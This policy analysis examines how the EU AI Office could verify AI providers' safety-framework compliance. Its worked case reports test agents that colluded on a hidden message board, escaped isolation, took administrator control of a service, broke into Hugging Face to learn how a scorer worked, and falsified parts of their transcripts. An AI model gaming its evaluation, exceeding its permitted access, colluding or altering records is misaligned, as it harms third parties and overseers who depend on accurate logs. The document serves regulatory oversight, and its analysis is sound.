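
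In September 2025, the FAA restored some of Boeing's delegated authority by letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare aircraft that Boeing's staff passed with those its own inspectors passed.

The AI Office could repeat the FAA's mistake with Southwest by accepting a provider's argument that a skipped test was low risk. It would be in a weaker position than the FAA, because Southwest could not rewrite the federal rule on accurate weights, whereas a provider can change the safety framework it has broken. The Code requires the provider to send the Office the new version, so officials can at least check whether the change came before or after the breach.

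### Four commitments and the evidence for each

To check whether a model provider follows its safety framework, the Office would need evidence staff produced during their work, rather than descriptions they wrote for the regulator. The table applies this to four commitments a framework might contain.

| Commitment | Evidence of practice | Power under the AI Act | What officials could not obtain by force |
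|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model when it reaches a set threshold | Training logs, test dates and versions, raw results | Article 91 for records; Article 92 to repeat the test | An interview with the testers |
| Approve a release only after reviewing the risks | Approval record, the version of the risk assessment that managers read, written objections | Article 91 | A seat at the meeting; an interview with someone who objected |
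| Secure the model weights | Access lists, download logs, security test results, dates when leavers lost access | Article 91 for records; Article 92 for the hosting infrastructure | A visit to the offices and data centres |
| Monitor how customers use the model | Alerts, reviewers' decisions, response times, staffing on each shift | Article 91 for records; ordinary accounts for tests | Observation of reviewers at work |

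The first commitment is the easiest to check. Suppose the San Francisco company promises to run cyber tests when training has used a certain amount of computation, which the training software logs automatically. If training passed that threshold on 3 May and the tests began on 20 June, the company was late, even if the model turned out to be safe.

Records can show that managers approved a model's release before receiving its test results. If the dates are in the right order, officials still need to know whether the managers read the results. A record of the managers' questions would help, as would evidence that they had sometimes delayed a release. If a committee has approved 25 releases in a row without one written question, the models may all have been safe, or the committee may be a formality. An aviation inspector would ask the committee's members separately about their last difficult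 decision.

To check how well the model weights are protected, officials could compare the personnel department's record of when engineers left with the security team's record of when it closed their accounts. If 60 engineers left last year and four of their accounts stayed open for a month afterward, that would be evidence that the written rule on closing accounts doesn't work. With access to the hosting infrastructure, officials could also check who can reach the weights today. Neither check would show whether colleagues share passwords or hold a secure door open for each other.

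Officials can test a company's monitoring without relying only on its records. They could use ordinary accounts in their own names to send 40 requests that the company has promised to detect, then use Article 91 to ask for every alert on those accounts. Officials would know in advance that the company should have detected all 40, so if staff had reviewed only ten, the company would have to explain the other 30. The test would not show how reviewers cope when thousands of real alerts are waiting.

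Such evidence rarely shows why people made a decision or whether anyone was afraid to object. The Office depends on conversations with staff and on outsiders the company has let in to find this out.

### Structured dialogue

The structured dialogue comes closest to an interview. The European Commission's text of Article 92(7) lists the same subjects an aviation inspector would raise. Officials could ask, as an inspector would, to speak separately to a tester, a security engineer and the manager who approved the release.

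The provider can refuse a dialogue, or send a lawyer and a policy director to every meeting. The article presents the dialogue as a step before requesting access to a model, which suits an investigation better than a yearly check of routine work. A misleading answer in a dialogue raises the same doubt about fines as a false Model Report, so officials should follow up important statements with a formal request for the records behind them.

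### The whistleblower tool

Staff can tell the Office about a broken commitment without the company's permission. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can write in any EU language and remain anonymous throughout, using a secure inbox to follow their report's progress and answer the Office's questions.

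An employee's report that "the cyber tests were not finished before launch" gives the Office only a suspicion. If the employee answers follow-up questions with the model version, the date and the name of the ticketing system, officials can write a precise request under Article 91. The company's own records can then prove the breach, and the employee need not appear as a witness.

A precise request may also reveal who talked. If only five people knew about the unfinished tests, the company will have few suspects. The Office can disguise its source by asking for the same records for several models, though this makes more work for everyone. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but it would be difficult to enforce for an engineer fired in San Francisco. Since January 2026, California has protected certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to state or federal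 authorities, but its law doesn't mention foreign regulators.

A complaint to a hotline helped start the Southwest audit, which gives some reason to take such reports seriously. But whistleblowers report only what they happen to see and are brave enough to disclose. An aviation inspector who receives no reports can still visit the night shift, whereas the AI Office won't know whether staff have nothing to report or don't trust the reporting tool.

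### External evaluators and compliance audits

Signatories of the Code must use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators can contradict a provider's claim that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack, but their contract may not give them access to launch decisions or security logs. The provider also chooses the evaluators and usually decides how much time they have.

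A compliance audit would instead examine whether the company follows its framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues discuss who could do such a review, what information the reviewer could see and how much the company should publish. They offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. They expect reviews to increase compliance and give outsiders more confidence. They also say that reviews could expose confidential information, add costs and damage a company's reputation, but that experience from other industries could help reduce these risks.

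In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors would have limited time and access. At the highest, they would continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that could detect deliberate deception. These levels describe how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whereas EASA's levels describe the company's system, so a company could pass an undemanding audit and still have a framework that nobody follows.

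There is more theory than practical experience of checking whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks. Anthropic's scaling policy, as it stood in 2025, committed the company to a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. In October 2025, METR reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but did not endorse all of its reasoning. The review was a useful trial of letting outsiders challenge a company's argument, but it examined a risk assessment rather than whether staff had followed the framework's commitments.

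### Can the indirect routes replace inspection?

A supporter of the present law could argue that the AI Office doesn't need on-site inspectors. An airline makes hundreds of flights a day, while an AI company makes perhaps a dozen major release decisions a year and records much of its work automatically. A whistleblower can tell the Office where to look, and the Office can then obtain the records under Article 91. Outside evaluators can check the technical claims, and the Office can resolve any remaining questions through a structured dialogue. The FAA's experience supports part of this argument, since its 300 audits of Boeing achieved less than a smaller number of well-chosen ones might have.

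The weakness is that an investigation can begin only if an insider speaks up or the company talks, discloses a problem or commissions an honest audit. Boeing's record suggests how much a regulator might miss if it relied on disclosure. Of nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance in three years, Boeing reported about 63% itself, and the FAA started the other 37%, roughly 400. Boeing might have disclosed some of those later. But it had reason to disclose, because it was already under regular inspection and the FAA waives penalties for companies that promptly report and correct inadvertent breaches. The AI Act offers model providers no such waiver, so they have less reason to come forward.

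The indirect routes are probably adequate for detecting a clear breach that leaves dates and logs, provided the Office asks regularly. They are poorly suited to discovering that managers discourage objections or that staff treat a safety review as a formality, because companies with those problems are the least likely to offer frank interviews or thorough audits.

The Office can rely less on providers' goodwill without a new law. Once a year, at an unpredictable time, it could send every provider of a model with systemic risk a request for the records of one randomly chosen recent decision. It could also request any compliance audit the provider already has. That might discourage companies from commissioning critical audits, so the Office would do better to treat companies more favourably if they find and correct their own breaches. A provider could still decline to let its engineers speak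 to officials, but it would have to hand over the records those engineers had made.

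## A worked case: the OpenAI test incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside researchers have published detailed accounts of the incident, so it is a good case for checking what the AI Office could find out with its own powers.

### Warnings, break-in and response

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day.

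OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

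OpenAI's staff had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had broken down, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
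- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced a security incident, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, another alert led to an investigation. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement the next day, told Hugging Face and began to contain them.

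OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### Five facts a supervisor would need

The table compares what OpenAI has disclosed with what the AI Office could obtain. The last column is hypothetical because Article 75a does not allow inspections to check whether a provider meets its duties for its models.

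| Fact | Voluntary disclosure so far | Document request | Model evaluation | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards the test required | The intended isolation, but not the internal rules behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether they were in place | That the isolation failed, and which safeguards were off | Yes, if the July settings and logs survive | Only for the present set-up | Yes, with the same limit on old records |
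| Who approved the test | No names | Yes, if anyone recorded it | No | Yes, also by interview |
| When staff noticed | Dates of the main alerts | Yes | No | Yes, including who knew and told nobody |
| What they did next | The main steps and a plan of action | Yes | Partly, by testing the new safeguards | Yes, including the reasons |

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. Isolation was therefore the main safeguard. OpenAI describes what its controls were designed to do but says the restrictions varied from test to test, so a supervisor would need the written rule for this one. Staff broke that rule if it required more than the isolation that failed, but if it required only that isolation, they may have followed an inadequate rule.

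An evaluation would come too late to examine the July set-up, because OpenAI has rebuilt the affected systems and its test environment no longer includes the service that the agents misused. Officials could still check some of OpenAI's claims about the new safeguards. OpenAI says, for example, that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Officials could run the system on the July transcripts, but they should also run it on several thousand harmless ones, because a monitor that raises an alarm at almost everything would also have caught this attack, and staff would soon ignore its alarms.

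OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the test. It describes a Safety Advisory Group that assesses models and safeguards, and a board committee above it, but it mentions them in connection with the remedies, not the launch. Possibly nobody gave specific approval, since OpenAI calls the testing routine. If engineers could start a cyber test of an unusually persistent model with the filters off and without specific approval, the Office would have learned something important about the company's safety framework. An approver should also have asked about impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

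The Office would learn more from the decisions of 27 June and 7 July than from the original approval. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, its existence was not apparent on 5 and 6 July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The Office could ask for the 27 June ticket with every message attached to it, the names of the people who read it, and the record of who restarted the tests. It could also request all earlier alerts about ExploitGym to see whether staff routinely let such runs continue.

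These records might show that the on-call employee closed the ticket in ten minutes, but probably not whether the employee did so because the activity seemed harmless or because they feared the reaction to stopping an expensive test. An aviation inspector would ask the employee and, separately, the employee's manager, but the AI Office can question them only if OpenAI agrees.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the embarrassing 27 June decision. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents during training and testing. The Office could request a copy of that review, which may explain more about the staff's decisions than the public report does. But voluntary openness can also replace a formal request, even though a formal request carries a clearer penalty for a false answer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that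 Virkkunen said the August requests had left out some developers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

OpenAI might refuse to hand over some of the most useful analysis. The security company CrowdStrike helped investigate the incident, and OpenAI says it retained its outside experts to assist its lawyers, so it could claim legal privilege over the experts' work. In EU competition law, privilege covers communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, but not with American lawyers. It is uncertain whether courts would apply the same limit under the AI Act. OpenAI would find it harder to withhold tickets and alerts that staff created before any lawyer became involved.

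### What METR saw and could not check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They received the messages posted on the agents' main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' unedited reasoning. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free model use that METR valued at about $400,000.

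OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit. It also picked 100 messages at random, traced them to the agents that had written them, and found that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The AI Office could check the completeness of records it requests in the same way, provided it first obtains the full list of messages.

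Some of METR's evidence was unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record, apparently as experiments. METR found no large-scale falsification but could not exclude it. Officials who treat automatic logs as independent evidence would likewise have to check whether the agents under investigation had altered them. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in the time available, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

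OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. Several matters were outside this scope:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate;
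- the warnings in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts came from the shorter period. METR could not ask the research model new questions because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's records and had to request each dataset.

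None of the seven questions concerned the conduct of OpenAI's staff. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of when staff noticed the problem and what they decided.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR states that the report notes any other removals important to its conclusions. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which matters for whether the AI Act applies. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls. An authority that can compel access does not depend on being invited back.

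METR wants future investigations to go further by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and examining whether the developer's remedies address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### Whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has an exclusion for research, development and prototyping, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model's release. These provisions give OpenAI a good argument that its research model was outside the Act.

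*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, supports this reading. Based on the exclusion and the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", it concludes that the duties on documentation, testing, security and incident reports apply only once a model is released. It describes this as a structural gap, because lawmakers designed the rules for finished models. It contrasts the Act with newer laws in California and Illinois. California's law counts the computation used in retraining, and Illinois's expressly includes development, although the main disclosure duties there still depend on deployment.

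Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. She considers the question especially important where companies use AI internally to develop new AI.

Two parts of the official texts support her position. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accordingly treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. For instance, if OpenAI used the research model to produce essential training data for its products, the Commission could argue that the Act already covered the model. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI had done so.

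Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle also begins with its large initial training run, and versions that the same company later develops from that run count as the same model. If the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same run, the Office could treat the research model as an unreleased version of a model on the market. OpenAI discloses only that the two are comparable in scale.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is broader than the Act's definition suggests. Its safety chapter commits signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Its security rules treat models as a possible insider threat. A Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

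The Code requires signatories to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI found evidence of its model's involvement on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July if the duty applied. The Commission confirmed on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI could argue that the Code explains how to fulfil Article 55 and cannot extend it, so the Code sets no reporting deadline for a model outside the Act. It could also argue that the break-in was not a serious incident under the Act's definition, which depends on actual harm.

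Virkkunen maintains that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models and that the EU has enough tools to deal with systems that escape control, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October. But even if that life cycle includes development, it remains unclear whether the Act imposes any duties for a model that never reaches the market. On 14 October, Euronews reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Commission still sent both companies specific questions about the incidents on 6 November.

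A case against OpenAI would be safest if it were based on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the roughly 700 attacking agents used it, that is about 35, and at least one of them ran its own code on a Hugging Face server. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model is released, so it would not cover tests of GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put the model on the EU market. OpenAI might reply that it never sold the version without filters, but this defence is weak because Article 55 applies to the model and requires the provider to test it for dangerous behaviour.

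The exclusion probably applies to the research model if OpenAI trained it separately and kept it away from its products. If the model came from the same training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, or OpenAI used it to build a product, the Commission has a reasonable case that the exclusion does not apply. The Office can request these facts under Article 91 when it checks OpenAI's compliance for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the dispute should limit its power to ask questions less than its power to impose fines or corrective measures.

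The timing also makes a fine difficult. Article 55 already applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August, so OpenAI could object that a fine for the July attack would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a breach, such as inadequate security, had continued into August.

### A serious event on a test flight

Suppose the invented airline with 40 aircraft flies one of them without passengers to check a repair. The crew slows the aircraft to test its protection against stalling. The protection fails, and the aircraft drops 3,000 feet before the pilots regain control. EU rules require a written programme and specially qualified pilots for the more demanding check flights, so there should be a document showing who planned this flight and what the crew was allowed to do.

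The aviation authority can visit the airline that day. Its inspectors can read the flight programme and training records, examine the aircraft and question the planner, the pilots and the accountable manager. They want to know whether the airline followed the rules and whether its safety management system had identified the risk. If necessary, the authority can stop further check flights at once. It can do all this without anyone first deciding whether the flight was part of the airline's commercial service.

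A separate body investigates why the event happened. EU law requires each member state to have a safety investigation authority, such as the BEA in France, that is independent of the aviation authority. Investigators can take control of the aircraft and its recorders, call witnesses and obtain records from the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation authority. They publish a report but do not assign blame or impose penalties. The law restricts the use of witness statements for purposes other than safety investigation, which makes it easier for a pilot to admit a mistake.

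The BEA investigated a real accident of this kind after an XL Airways Germany Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft before its return to the owner. Investigators found that frozen water had blocked sensors that the stall protection depended on, and that the crew had done a low-speed check at too low an altitude. They recommended clearer rules for such flights, which the EU later adopted. An investigation limited to whether the airline had broken existing rules might have missed that the rules were inadequate.

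No independent body has comparable powers over AI incidents in the EU. The AI Office would have to both find the causes and enforce the law, so an engineer who spoke frankly might be helping to build a case against their employer. METR's purpose was closer to that of an accident investigator, but OpenAI set the dates, supplied the records and could remove passages from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the same access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air accidents, and suggested making this compulsory for severe incidents.

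An independent AI investigator would also need early warnings. If AI providers had to report near misses, as airlines do, OpenAI might have had to report the 27 June alert two weeks before the break-in. Someone outside the company could then have asked why the test was still running.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the incidents involved misconfigured tests dating back to April.

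The same tools would be useful here. A document request would be the best place to start, because settings and change records should show who configured each test and whether anyone checked the configuration. An evaluation could measure how readily a Claude model attacks a real system by mistake, but it would not show who made the set-up error. The Office would again need the company's agreement to question that person.

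The legal position also depends on each model's status. Anthropic can rely on the research exclusion more easily for the internal model than for the two named ones. However, the Office would need the dates of each test and of each model's EU release. It should also ask when staff first saw signs of the April incidents, because Anthropic did not disclose them until the end of July.
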